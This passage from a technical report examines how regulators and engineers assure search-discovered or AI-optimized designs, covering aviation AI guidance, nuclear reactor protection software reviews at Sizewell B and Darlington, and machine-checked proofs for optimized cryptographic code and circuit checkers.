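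EASA proposes "learning assurance" in place of tracing code to requirements. Developers still have to define what the system should do and the conditions it will operate in. They have to show that the training data are accurate and represent those conditions, and that they controlled the training process. They also need evidence that the network performs well on inputs it has not seen, that small changes in the input do not disrupt its performance, and that operators will detect any decline in performance once it is in use. Users need an explanation suited to their task, which is a much weaker requirement than a complete account of how the network works.

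None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, this proposal covers data-driven AI, and a second, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. In September 2026 EASA still described the first as a proposal, and its list of recent work did not include the second. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows this phase running until 2027.

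SAE, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing an industry standard, AS6983, which should give developers a more detailed process to follow. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still described the standard as forthcoming in August 2026.

### Rules tied to the technique

One criticism of this approach is that the rules depend on whether engineers used machine learning rather than on how well anyone can check the result, which is what matters for safety. EASA's concept paper defines AI broadly enough to include the ACAS X table, since the definition covers any technology that makes decisions for objectives that people set. But the guidance in Issue 02 applies only to machine learning. An optimized table can therefore be approved as ordinary data, while a network that copies it needs full evidence about its training. A binary decision diagram of the same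 table would also avoid those requirements, even though a reviewer would probably find it just as hard to read.

Much of that extra evidence would add little for the hybrid, because the team has a complete reference for the right answers. A proof that the hybrid matches the table remains valid however badly the training data was chosen. Evidence about training matters far more for a system that uses camera images to guide a landing, one of the examples in EASA's concept paper. Nobody can write down the right answer for every possible image, so the safety case depends heavily on the quality of the data.

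Some of the questions about data could usefully be applied to the optimized table too, because its dependence on past traffic is the same weakness as a network's dependence on its training data. A rule that covers only machine learning would not address this weakness in the table.

Singling out machine learning is practical because a regulator can easily tell whether a developer trained a network, but may have to argue over how checkable a design is. Networks can also behave unexpectedly between tested points, unlike a table with nearest-neighbor lookup. These are good reasons to require more evidence for a network by default, but they don't justify ignoring a proof that removes the concern.

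EASA already suggests that an AI development tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The same exception would make sense for an onboard neural network if its developers prove that it matches an approved reference throughout its operating range and a separate checker confirms the proof. The developers would still need evidence that the reference gives good advice and that the flight computer runs the network correctly, as they would for a table.

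## Reactor protection systems

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor when measurements move outside safe limits. It is in effect a runtime monitor for the whole plant, and nuclear regulators want it to be simpler and better understood than the equipment it monitors. Their reviews of two early computer-based systems, at Sizewell B in England and Darlington in Canada, relied heavily on analyzing the finished code. Much of that analysis would have worked just as well on code found by search.

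### Channels, voting and shared flaws

The Sizewell B system monitors, among other things, the neutron flux in the core, the power per meter of fuel, control rods that are out of line, and how close the cooling water is to forming a film of steam that would insulate the fuel (Wilson, *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*). If a value crosses its limit, the system trips the reactor, usually by dropping control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction.

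Four separate channels make this decision, and the reactor trips if any two agree. One faulty channel can therefore neither prevent a shutdown nor cause a needless one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each channel fails to respond on 1 in 100 demands, independently of the others. The system fails only if at least three channels fail together, which has a probability of

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

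or about 4 in a million. Now suppose that all four channels run the same program, and that a flaw in it disables them all on 1 in 10,000 demands. The probability rises to about 104 in a million, 26 times as high, and better hardware would barely reduce it.

Regulators want a second protection system that works differently from the first. If the first fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and the second independently fails on 1 in 1,000, both fail together on about 1 in 10 million.

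Simplicity makes shared flaws easier to find. In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend technology that is as simple as possible for the job, so that engineers can analyze how it might fail. Nobody could memorize a circuit like Thompson's, but the regulators note that reactor operators can memorize their reactors' logic circuits and quickly notice when one malfunctions.

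### What the standards and the NRC require

Two international standards cover the development of the most safety-critical equipment, which performs "category A" functions. IEC 60880 covers software, and IEC 62566 covers chips whose logic is written in a hardware description language, a kind of programming language for circuits. As CNSC, ONR and NRC point out, IEC 60880 also has requirements for the software tools that developers use, and a search program would be such a tool.

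The NRC treats circuits written in a hardware description language as software too. Its reviewers follow the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which explains how to judge an applicant's defenses against common-cause failure in digital systems. The guidance is based on the premise that design flaws can survive good development and testing, and that nobody can predict how likely they are to cause a failure.

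An applicant must find where one flaw could disable several parts of a system. For each place, it must show that it has reasonably prevented the failure, that something else would limit the consequences, or that the risk is insignificant. Otherwise the plant needs a different way to do the same or an equivalent job, such as a separate automatic system or a manual control. Operators normally also need displays and controls in the main control room that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

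The applicant can also eliminate a possible common-cause failure from further consideration. NRC reviewers accept three main ways of doing this for the most important systems. The first is diversity within the system. To count as diverse, parts must not share resources, such as power supplies or memory, whose failure could defeat the safety function, or engineering tools whose failure could affect them all.

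The second is complete testing. Engineers must test every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every transition between operating modes. They must compare all the outputs with answers prepared in advance, and the device they test must accurately represent the one they install.

Whether exhaustive testing is practical depends mostly on whether the device has a memory. A circuit that only counts four votes has 16 input combinations, which can be tested almost instantly. If it also remembers earlier votes, the tests have to cover sequences of inputs. There are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of ten steps, which would take 13 days to test at a million per second. Sequences of 20 steps would take 38 billion years. Continuous measurements also add to the testing time. If a converter turns each measurement into one of 4,096 values, testing every combination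 of three inputs takes 19 hours at the same rate, and four inputs take nine years.

The third way is to propose and justify another approach. The NRC gives the example of a watchdog timer, which operates independently of the software and puts equipment into a safe state if the software stops responding. The applicant has to explain which causes of failure the approach addresses and how to demonstrate that it works. A formal proof could probably qualify, since it can cover every sequence without running any.

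### Sizewell B

A British minister told Parliament that Sizewell B would have two protection systems (Hansard, 1989). A computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would protect against the more likely ones.

An example with invented numbers shows why this division makes sense. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100 years, and regulators want it to lead to an accident less than once in 10 million years. The protection may then fail on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands. Showing this for one computer system would take about 460,000 tests without a failure, by the testing formula given earlier. Two different systems could meet the same limit with a far weaker reliability claim for each, as long as they fail independently. If the fault occurs only once in 10,000 years, a single system that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands is enough.

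The nuclear inspectorate also published its requirements for the software. A minister said in 1991 that the inspectorate would not consent to the use of the primary system until Nuclear Electric, the plant's operator, had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

Westinghouse supplied the software, and Nuclear Electric had it analyzed after it was written. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The analysts used MALPAS, a set of tools from a British government laboratory. For each routine, an analyst can specify what must be true before it runs and what must be true afterward, and MALPAS helps check whether the code meets this specification. For a routine that counts votes, for example, the second condition might be that the output is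 "trip" if at least two of the four inputs are "trip", and "no trip" otherwise.

In a 1992 paper that Ward cites, two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, addressed compiler errors. The paper was on showing that the contents of the plant's memory chips were equivalent to the source code, which is the same idea as translation validation.

British engineers have also used statistical testing. At Dungeness B, another nuclear plant, they tested replacement software for a data-processing and control system 395 times, with inputs chosen to represent real use, and saw no failures. This gave them 98% confidence that the most critical parts would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. That is a much weaker claim than a primary protection system needs, but such tests can reveal mistakes in the specification that a proof would miss.

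The analysis methods from Sizewell B are still in use. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering firm Atkins will use MALPAS to verify the protection software for two new British reactors, in the largest formal proof yet done with the tool.

### Two kinds of evidence in Britain

British regulators now expect two kinds of evidence for computer-based safety systems. The first shows the quality of production, meaning how well the developers specified, built and tested the system. The second comes from independent confidence-building measures, which are checks on the finished product by people who did not develop it.

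The power company EDF uses commercial analysis tools for the second kind, according to MathWorks' *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace*. For its most critical class of equipment, EDF proves that the code is free of certain run-time errors, such as division by zero. In one project, it found 0.07 defects per 1,000 lines of code. MathWorks sells the tools, and a low defect count does not rule out a misunderstanding of what the system should do.

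### Darlington

In 1982 Ontario Hydro decided to put all the shutdown logic for its new Darlington plant into software, a first for a Canadian reactor. The plant had two independent shutdown systems, with different designs and computers. Kelly, who worked on the review that followed, reports in *Parnas Tables* that one system had 7,000 lines of Fortran and the other 13,000 lines of Pascal.

By 1987 programmers had written the software and tested it extensively, but many of the design documents did not exist. The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, thought that the software worked but was not of high quality. It rejected a first attempt at verification and turned to the computer scientist David Parnas for advice. Ontario Hydro reluctantly agreed to his plan, which Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe:

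1. The developers write a mathematically precise description of what each shutdown system should do, in the form of tables.
2. A team of analysts works out from the code what each part of the program actually does, and writes that down as tables too.
3. A separate team compares the two sets of tables and investigates every difference.
4. The company and the regulator go through the results together, with an independent moderator.

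Kelly gives an example of a routine that averages readings from 12 detectors in groups of three. The Fortran code handles one detector each time it runs and keeps counters and running totals between runs, which makes it hard to follow. A simplified table for one group is much clearer:

| Condition | Average power |
|---|---|
| At least one reading is valid, and the total of the valid readings is within limits | Total of the valid readings, divided by their number |
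| Any other case | A fixed default value |

A reader can see at once that the two rows cover every case, but the real tables were much longer. Only 34 of the 433 lines in this file were executable, yet its tables took up about 21 pages. The tables for the whole project filled 24 thick binders, and analysts did almost all the work by hand.

Kelly estimates that the verification cost more than $18 million, roughly the cost of paying 60 people $100 an hour for a year of 60-hour weeks. But the plant was ready to run, and Ontario Hydro had borrowed heavily to build it. Even on Kelly's lower estimate of construction costs, interest came to about $1.8 million a day, so ten days of delay cost about as much as the verification.

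The board licensed the plant in 1990 for a limited term. It was satisfied that the shutdown systems would work safely but did not allow any changes to them, because checking even a small change might have meant repeating the whole review. It also told Ontario Hydro to redesign the software to make it easier to maintain.

### What Ontario Hydro redesigned

Engineers designed the new software so that each likely change would affect only one module. Where possible, they proved results for a range of values, so that they could later adjust a constant within that range without a new proof. Each subprogram read all its inputs, then did its calculations, then set its outputs, which made it easier to analyze. The team also split verification into two smaller steps, checking the design against the requirements and the code against the design.

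Because the regulator had followed the development process, this time it examined only one part of the software in detail, which it chose after the work was finished. Wassyng and colleagues think this is a good model because developers cannot predict which part the regulator will choose.

Kelly is much more critical. He says the company spent more than $30 million without increasing safety, while the formal process ignored real issues such as the compiler and timing. Lawford and Wassyng, in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, reply that any formal method would have been hard to apply to software developed without verification in mind.

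Kelly makes a good point about the compiler, and the Sizewell B engineers dealt with that gap. His claim about safety is less convincing. Even if the software was already correct, the regulator had no good way to know this before the review, and had to decide whether to let the reactor start.

### How a search-discovered design would fare

Each of these approaches puts up a different obstacle to a search-discovered design, and each offers a way around it.

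| Approach | Main obstacle | Most promising route |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60880 and IEC 62566 | Nobody carried out the design step, and the search program may introduce faults | Independent verification of the output, as with the compiler MTU uses |
| NRC guidance | Systems designed with the same search tool may not count as diverse | Complete testing, a justified alternative such as proof, or a different backup |
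| Darlington | A small change may produce an entirely new design | Automatic comparison with precise requirements after every change |
| UK | Weak evidence of production quality | Strong independent checks on the finished design |

The easiest case is a small circuit without memory, such as one that counts four votes. Engineers could test all 16 input combinations or prove that the circuit matches a simple reference. The NRC's testing criteria apply to the finished device, so the result would be equally valid whether a person or a search designed it. Thompson's tone detector would fail these criteria because it depended on the timing of its inputs and on electrical effects that varied from chip to chip.

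If the same search program and simulator produced both a primary system and its backup, checking each design separately would not make the two diverse. The NRC's condition about shared engineering tools seems to rule out such a pair unless the applicant can show that no error in those tools could affect both systems. An ordinary hardwired backup would avoid the problem.

Darlington's requirement for maintainable software would be harder to satisfy with a search-discovered design. When engineers change one limit in a conventional program, they can usually identify the module it affects, but changing the specification and running a search again may change the whole design. This matters less if a tool can check the new design completely in an hour, since the board objected to repeating a year of manual work. Such a tool still needs a precise specification, and Darlington's requirements documents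 were not detailed enough to serve as one.

Checking only part of the logic would also provide less assurance than it did at Darlington. There, the same people had followed the same process throughout, so finding one part to be good was evidence about the rest. Nothing in a search ensures that the logic it produces is of uniform quality, so a regulator would have to examine all of it or have a proof checker do so.

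The British system may be the most flexible. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) explains that UK law mostly sets out what operators must achieve and leaves them to decide how, provided they keep risks as low as reasonably practicable. An operator could therefore argue that a complete proof makes up for the missing design process. It would also have to explain why a reactor needs a search-discovered design when a simpler one is available.

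### What nuclear regulators say about AI

CNSC, ONR and NRC sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does on its own. They put AI-optimized protection algorithms in the most demanding group, where people may not have time to check an output before the plant acts on it. Tools that help design safety systems are in a different group. A failure there could be just as serious, but engineers have time to verify the output, and the regulators expect them to do so thoroughly.

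This distinction matters for search-discovered designs. A neural network that decides when to trip a reactor belongs in the first group. A search program that produces a fixed circuit, which engineers verify before installing, fits better in the second.

The three regulators also write that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". This claim seems too strong for a component that no longer changes. The testing formula works for any fixed design, including a neural network, under the same conditions as for other software. The regulators' warning about AI systems that keep learning is better supported, because earlier test results soon become obsolete. They also accept that better verification methods may emerge, but these would have to be clearly demonstrated before anyone relied on AI where a failure could have serious consequences. Their paper sets no requirements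 and is not formal guidance.

In April 2026 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's international RegLab project released a report on AI that monitors plant data for signs of trouble. Regulators, operators and developers had worked through a mock safety case over two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). The agency summarizes the findings in *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. Participants concluded that explainable AI is essential to support a safety case but not enough where a failure would be serious. Plants would still need several independent layers of protection, and developers would need high-quality data that represent the conditions of use. The report recommends working groups on standards for verifying AI and on the practical limits of its use.

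ONR published its own study that month, covering AI that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds and AI that helps to characterize and sort nuclear waste. ONR found no fundamental reason why either would conflict with existing rules, though it approved neither. The target for weld inspection is to detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence. By the testing formula, finding 29 such defects in a row would be enough to show this. Showing with the same confidence that a protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands would take about 3,000 successful tests.

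Research that ONR commissioned, also published in April 2026, found no suitable way yet to assure the safety of AI whose failure would have significant consequences. The researchers were more optimistic about combining AI with conventional technology. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), by the British safety consultancy Adelard, sets out the further work ONR would need to do to regulate such systems.

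In the United States, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI. A contractor had identified possible gaps in 71 of the guides and recommended, among other things, new guidance on testing for rare events and on fail-safe design in safety systems. An NRC working group then took up the recommendations. In March 2026 the agency released two draft volumes titled *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026). Its web pages now mostly call AI "super intelligence", following an executive order of September 2026, but the NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that the term refers to the same technologies as before.

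### Whether the rules keep old equipment in service

Critics can argue that such demanding reviews make plants less safe by discouraging them from replacing old equipment. The NRC acknowledges that digital systems offer significant operational and maintenance benefits. Manufacturers have stopped making some of the hardware instruments in EDF's plants, so the company has to justify software replacements. Darlington's computers were old when the redesign began, and for several years the plant could not improve its shutdown software.

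Much of the cost comes from checking systems late and by hand. Modern tools have made proof and comparison much cheaper, and operators can agree with the regulator on the evidence before they build anything. Regulators have also relaxed some rules. In 2023 the NRC's commissioners decided to let applicants use risk analysis to justify omitting a separate automatic backup in some cases.

A better design would also bring less benefit here than in most of the other cases. Comparing measurements with limits and counting votes takes little computing power, so a faster or smaller circuit would not make a reactor noticeably safer. A search might help more with complicated calculations, such as estimating how close the fuel is to overheating. A more accurate estimate could prevent needless shutdowns or let the plant run at higher power. An operator could keep a simple, conservative limit as a backup,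 although it would restrict how much of the extra performance the plant could use.

Search-discovered designs may be more useful in the systems that run the plant day to day. US rules require these to be sufficiently separate from the protection system, but the quality of the controller still matters, even when the protection system is simple. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI system that recommends less turbine maintenance and so causes more sudden shutdowns. If the protection system has to act ten times a year instead of once, it will fail ten times as often, even though it is just as reliable each time.

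## Code and algorithms that come with machine-checked proofs

A reviewer can test a vote-counting circuit on every input and ignore where its design came from. Cryptographic arithmetic works on numbers hundreds of bits long, which rules out exhaustive testing, but much of it is simple enough to prove correct for every input. Engineers therefore let automated searches rewrite some very security-sensitive code and rely on a proof that the finished code is correct.

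### How CryptOpt searches

When a browser opens a secure connection, the browser and the server multiply very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. Even a rare mistake in this arithmetic can be serious, because an attacker can look for inputs that trigger it. The code also has to be fast, so programmers often write it by hand in assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. Ordinary compilers produce slower code, partly because many of their optimizations target branches and loops, which this code mostly avoids.

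In 2023, Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, in *CryptOpt*, presented a program that finds such code by random search:

1. An existing tool called Fiat Cryptography writes a program for the chosen prime, with a proof that it computes the right answer. The program is a plain list of additions, multiplications and similar operations.
2. CryptOpt translates the list into machine instructions, picking a valid order and suitable instructions at random.
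3. It makes one random change, either moving an operation or using a different instruction for the same job.
4. It runs the old and new versions repeatedly on the real processor, in shuffled order, and keeps the new one unless its median time is worse.
5. It tries 200,000 changes in all. The first 20,000 go to 20 different starting points, and only the best of these continues.
6. A checker then tries to prove that the winner is equivalent to the program from step 1.

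One small example computes Z² + (Y + Z) × X + Z. The initial version has 17 instructions, some of which save carry bits that a later addition would otherwise overwrite. Moving one addition earlier lets the processor use a carry immediately, and changing another instruction removes the need to clear the carry first. These two changes reduce the count to 11.

Like Thompson's circuit search, CryptOpt scores its candidates on real hardware and can exploit effects that nobody has modeled. But in CryptOpt those effects change only how fast the code runs, because the proof shows that the code computes the right answer.

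### A checker with its own proof

The checker runs the original program and the one found by search on symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula. Suppose the original adds a and b and then c, while the new program adds b and c and then a. The checker reduces both formulas to the same sorted list of three terms, which it stores only once. Since both outputs reduce to the same stored formula, the programs agree for all values of a, b and c. Other rules cover cases such as carries that are always zero.

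Kuepper and colleagues proved the CryptOpt checker correct in Coq. Alive2 relies on a large general-purpose solver that users have to trust. The CryptOpt checker leaves out most of what such a solver can do, which made it small enough to prove correct. It may reject correct code that it can't match to the original, but the only loss is some speed. Users don't have to trust the search, just as they don't have to trust CompCert's register allocator. Checking took under four seconds for 14 of the 18 functions they tried, and about five minutes for the slowest.

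This works partly because the team designed the search and the checker together. CryptOpt makes only changes that should preserve the program's meaning, and the checker handles exactly those kinds of change. The team also tried STOKE, an older tool that changes instructions more freely and combines correctness and speed in one score. In most attempts, STOKE timed out or produced code that would not assemble or gave wrong results.

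### What the search gained

On average across ten processors, CryptOpt's code ran 1.74 times as fast as code from the GCC compiler and 1.40 times as fast as code from the Clang compiler. For multiplication on the curve that Bitcoin uses, it was 2.62 times as fast as GCC's code. For two of the largest multiplications, it was 2% to 3% slower.

Those averages overstate the practical benefit, because many cryptographic libraries already use hand-written assembly. Kuepper and colleagues also put their functions into existing libraries and timed complete elliptic-curve calculations:

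| Library code | Before | With CryptOpt's functions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, Curve25519, first version | 530,000 cycles | 524,000 cycles |
| OpenSSL, Curve25519, second version | 455,000 cycles | 461,000 cycles |
| Bitcoin library, hand-written assembly | 547,000 cycles | 527,000 cycles |

The Bitcoin library's ordinary C version took 530,000 cycles, so CryptOpt beat the best existing code there by less than 1%. CryptOpt's main advantage is matching expert work automatically and adding a proof. Generating and checking all 18 functions took 20 to 40 hours per machine, and engineers can repeat the process when a new processor comes out. On the newest Intel chips of the time, CryptOpt produced the fastest code for both curves. The project has published its verified assembly in the Fiat Cryptography repository.

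### SLOTHY and Amazon's cryptographic code

Amazon uses a different kind of search for s2n-bignum, its library of large-number arithmetic. Processors work on several instructions at once, but they stall when an instruction needs a result that isn't ready or a part of the chip that is busy. A program called SLOTHY encodes these limits as constraints, and a solver searches for the best order of instructions.

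In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) explain how engineers prove the reordered code correct. The engineers start with a slower version that is easier to verify and prove that it gives the right answer. They then optimize it in stages, proving after each stage that the new version is equivalent to the previous one. When SLOTHY has only changed the order of the instructions, the proof script uses a map of where each one went to confirm that the code still produces the same result.

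The team did this for 15 pairs of routines, using 19,000 lines of proof. SLOTHY and two other optimizers together raised the throughput of basic arithmetic by up to 38%, and that of the elliptic-curve operations built from it by up to 23%.

The s2n-bignum proofs use HOL Light, a proof system in which a trusted core of about 400 lines of code has to construct every theorem. According to the project's own account of its proofs' limits, nobody since 2003 has found a bug in that core that would let it prove something false. The proofs also apply to the bytes of the finished machine code, so they don't depend on a compiler or assembler being correct.

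The same methods support mlkem-native, a library for ML-KEM, a US key-exchange standard designed to resist quantum computers. An Amazon talk, SoS-VO's *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, reports that the SLOTHY scheduler optimized the library's code for Arm processors. On Amazon's Graviton chips, the library ran 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as earlier implementations, although SLOTHY probably accounts for only part of the speedup.

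The mlkem-native library is widely deployed. Amazon's main cryptographic library, AWS-LC, includes it and handles billions of operations a day. Kostic (2026) reports in *AWS-LC Deploying Formally Verified PQ Crypto at Scale* that rustls, a popular library for secure connections, uses AWS-LC by default. The Open Quantum Safe project also uses mlkem-native as its default version of ML-KEM.

### Timing leaks

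A program can give the right answer every time and still reveal a secret through its running time. Mazzucato and colleagues compare two short programs that check whether a guess matches a secret key. One stops at the first mismatch, while the other always checks the whole key. They are functionally equivalent, so either would pass a proof of equivalence.

An attacker who can time the first program learns how much of a guess was right and can work out the key one byte at a time. A 16-byte key then takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2^128, a 39-digit number. The first program is also usually faster, so a search that rewards speed would tend to pick it.

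CryptOpt limits its search to avoid producing code that leaks secrets through timing. None of its changes can add a branch or make a memory address depend on secret data, and its checker rejects any program that contains a jump. But its main theorem covers only the outputs and the state of memory and registers, so the argument about timing is not part of the proof.

Amazon's engineers have since extended their proofs to cover timing. Their model records every branch and every memory address a program uses, and they prove that this record depends only on public information, such as the length of the input. Mazzucato and colleagues did this for a routine of 1,033 instructions, and its proof grew from 2,303 lines to 2,633.

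According to the s2n-bignum project, its library has included such proofs since late 2025, and they now cover every function that AWS-LC uses. They also show that these functions stay within their assigned memory, which the earlier correctness proofs did not guarantee. The mlkem-native project reports equivalent proofs for all its Arm and x86 assembly.

The hardware can still leak information, partly because the proofs can't guarantee that a processor takes the same time to execute an instruction whatever the data. Arm and Intel offer settings that guarantee this for certain instructions, but AMD has no equivalent. The model behind the proofs also leaves out changes in power use or clock speed, and speculative execution, in which a processor starts work before it is known to be needed.

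### Gaps between the proofs and the running system

A proof about machine code needs a mathematical model of the processor, and Amazon's engineers wrote theirs by hand from the manufacturers' manuals. To catch mistakes in it, an automated test picks random instructions, runs them on both the model and a real chip, and compares the results. Each session lasts 30 minutes on eight processor cores. The test can't cover every combination, and it would not catch a passing fault such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray.

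The deployed code may also differ from the proved code. Other projects often take the assembly source and build it themselves, and the mlkem-native project notes that some assemblers swap the operands of certain instructions to save space. The resulting code may be equivalent, but its bytes differ from those covered by the proof. As of that account, the project had only proposed a tool to let users compare their build with the proved code.

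Assurance also weakens where the assembly meets the C code. The Amazon Web Services (2026) slides list 36 HOL Light proofs for the ML-KEM assembly and 191 proofs for its C code. The C proofs use a different tool, CBMC, and mainly show that the code avoids errors such as integer overflow and reading outside its memory. They do not show that it gives the answers the standard requires. CBMC also has no small trusted core, so a bug anywhere in it could make a false result look proved.

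Engineers keep the two sets of proofs consistent by hand. In one case, a HOL Light proof shows that a routine's outputs never exceed 23,594 in size, and the C proofs assume that they stay below 23,595. These bounds agree, but the proofs might not catch a typing error in one of them. Apple has published proofs meant to show that its own code for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a related signature standard, follows the federal standards.

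Finally, the specification may be wrong. This is unlikely for multiplication, because the specification is little more than "multiply these numbers and take the remainder". The s2n-bignum developers acknowledge that the specifications for newer routines, such as the SHA-3 hash functions, look more like programs and could more easily contain an unnoticed mistake, so they still run standard conformance tests.

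### Bugs in a verified library

Such gaps have already caused failures. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a November 2025 case in libcrux, a library that the company Cryspen promotes for its formal verification. Given the same starting data, its ML-DSA code produced different keys and signatures on different computers. The bug was in unverified code that filled in for a missing processor instruction.

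In February 2026 Symbolic Software announced five more vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Its *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) says that Cryspen responded by blocking the firm's account and closing its proposed fixes. Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the company always tells users what it verifies and what it assumes, and that it had begun revising its documentation to make this clearer.

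A review by the researcher Kobeissi found 13 problems in libcrux and related libraries, according to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in the specifications and proofs. The nine are a reason to state exactly which code a proof covers. The other four are more worrying, because a buyer who checked only whether the code had a proof would have missed them.

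None of these failures came from automated search, but a reviewer of search-discovered code would still need to ask which functions have proofs, what happens on a processor without the expected instructions, and whether anyone independent has read the specification.

### Encryption code accepted on tests

Google's researchers used AlphaEvolve to speed up fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* reports that a search lasting up to 24 hours on 100 of Google's AI chips cut the time for one central operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. Two operations in another encryption scheme became 1.18 and 1.31 times as fast.

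This code passed correctness tests but has no proof of equivalence. For the first scheme, the tests encrypted random inputs, ran the new code, decrypted the results and compared them with the expected answers. For the second, the tests used a hidden set of fixed cases. A programmer then reviewed the best candidate before merging it. According to the paper, automatic equivalence checking for this kind of code is an unsolved research problem.

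AlphaEvolve's biggest single improvement came from removing a step that converted numbers to 8-bit integers, which nearly halved the running time at that stage. Removing the step is safe because the numbers always lie between 0 and 255, which the existing format can already represent. A proof could show that this range always holds.

Random tests are especially bad at finding rare arithmetic errors. If a faulty carry causes a wrong result for only one in 2^64 random inputs, running a million tests a second for a year would have less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of finding it. An attacker who studied the code might construct such an input directly.

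The comparison with CryptOpt is somewhat unfair to AlphaEvolve, because AlphaEvolve may restructure a program in ways that no small set of rules covers. That freedom helps it find larger improvements but makes it harder to check that the new program is equivalent to the original. Tests and human review seem reasonable for an experimental library. For code that protects a critical service, a sensible requirement would be to limit the search to changes that a checker can handle, or to wait for a proof of the final version.

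### Evolving a hardware checker

Engineers can also check each answer a program gives, as translation validation does for compilers. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *IC3-Evolve*, where a language model rewrote parts of a tool that checks digital circuits.

The tool uses an algorithm called IC3 to determine whether a circuit can reach a forbidden state. If it can, IC3 gives a sequence of inputs that leads there. If it can't, IC3 gives a set of states that contains the starting state but no forbidden states, and that the circuit cannot leave. Separate programs can replay the inputs or check the set without relying on IC3.

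IC3's speed depends on many small choices, such as which possibility to explore next. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex propose changes to these choices, each adding at most 80 lines of code, and ran every modified version on 100 circuits. They rejected any version that gave an answer without valid evidence, no matter how fast it was, and kept the others only if they improved performance.

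After 200 rounds, they tested the result on circuits that had played no part in the search:

| Version | Public circuits solved (of 100) | Industrial circuits solved (of 302) |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 75 | 187 |
| Original with a better logic solver | 85 | 198 |
| rIC3, a recent competition winner | 89 | 182 |
| Evolved program | 94 | 225 |

The second row is the fairest baseline because its program used the same logic solver as the evolved one. The evolved program solved 27 more industrial circuits than this older version. All of that gain came from proving circuits safe, while the number of circuits in which it found faults fell from 38 to 36. A team that mainly wants to find bugs might therefore prefer the older version.

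One rejected change would have raised the number of circuits solved in the search by nine, but its answers failed the independent check. A search that scored changes only by the number of circuits solved would have kept it.

Valid answers on 100 circuits don't prove that the program will be right about the next one, so Miao and colleagues claim too much when they present this procedure as a way to keep unsound changes out of the finished tool. Users can solve this by continuing to check the evidence for every answer. If the checking programs work, a faulty change would then waste time but could not make anyone accept an unsafe circuit.

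### How far proofs can extend

All these examples have an unusually clear standard of correctness. Mathematics defines the remainder after division, and a published document defines ML-KEM. Correct behavior has no equivalent definition for a power grid or an aircraft encounter, and people disagree about how much formal verification can achieve in those settings.

The optimistic case is that a proof can be useful without a complete description of the world. The C proofs for mlkem-native rule out whole classes of memory errors, even though they don't show that the code computes the right answer. A model can also use ranges instead of exact predictions, as in the ACAS X analysis, which covered any pilot who responded within certain limits. And engineers can test a model against reality, as Amazon does with its processor model.

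Skeptics can reply that a specification omits the hazards nobody thought of. Even a processor, which people designed and documented, has timing effects that its model leaves out. Engineers can also easily test a processor model with random instructions, but they can't produce thousands of rare storms or equipment failures to test a grid model. Wider ranges provide limited help because the system must then guard against additional unlikely cases, such as the slowest pilots in the ACAS X analysis.

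As skeptics point out, no proof can make a physical system unconditionally safe. This is a reason to examine the proof's assumptions, and it applies equally to controllers that engineers wrote by hand. A regulator could ask developers to state each assumption as something measurable, such as a maximum sensor error. A runtime monitor could then switch to a simpler controller when a measurement goes outside its limit, but it could not detect a hazard that nobody had thought to measure.

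Proofs about cryptographic arithmetic rest on few enough assumptions that where the code came from hardly matters. A ban on search-discovered designs would exclude CryptOpt's proved functions while allowing hand-written assembly that has passed only tests. A better rule would require proofs of correctness and timing for the exact bytes in use, and a list of everything the proofs don't cover.

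## Arithmetic circuits and processors designed by AI

Unlike a faulty cryptographic library, a faulty circuit cannot be fixed with an update once it has been manufactured. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), the chip design company Verkor puts the cost of one set of manufacturing masks for the most advanced chips at over $30 million. Chipmakers therefore have good reason to check a search-discovered circuit before they build it. They can prove that an adder is correct for every input, but AI agents have also begun to design whole processors, which are much harder to check.

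### How equivalence checking works for circuits

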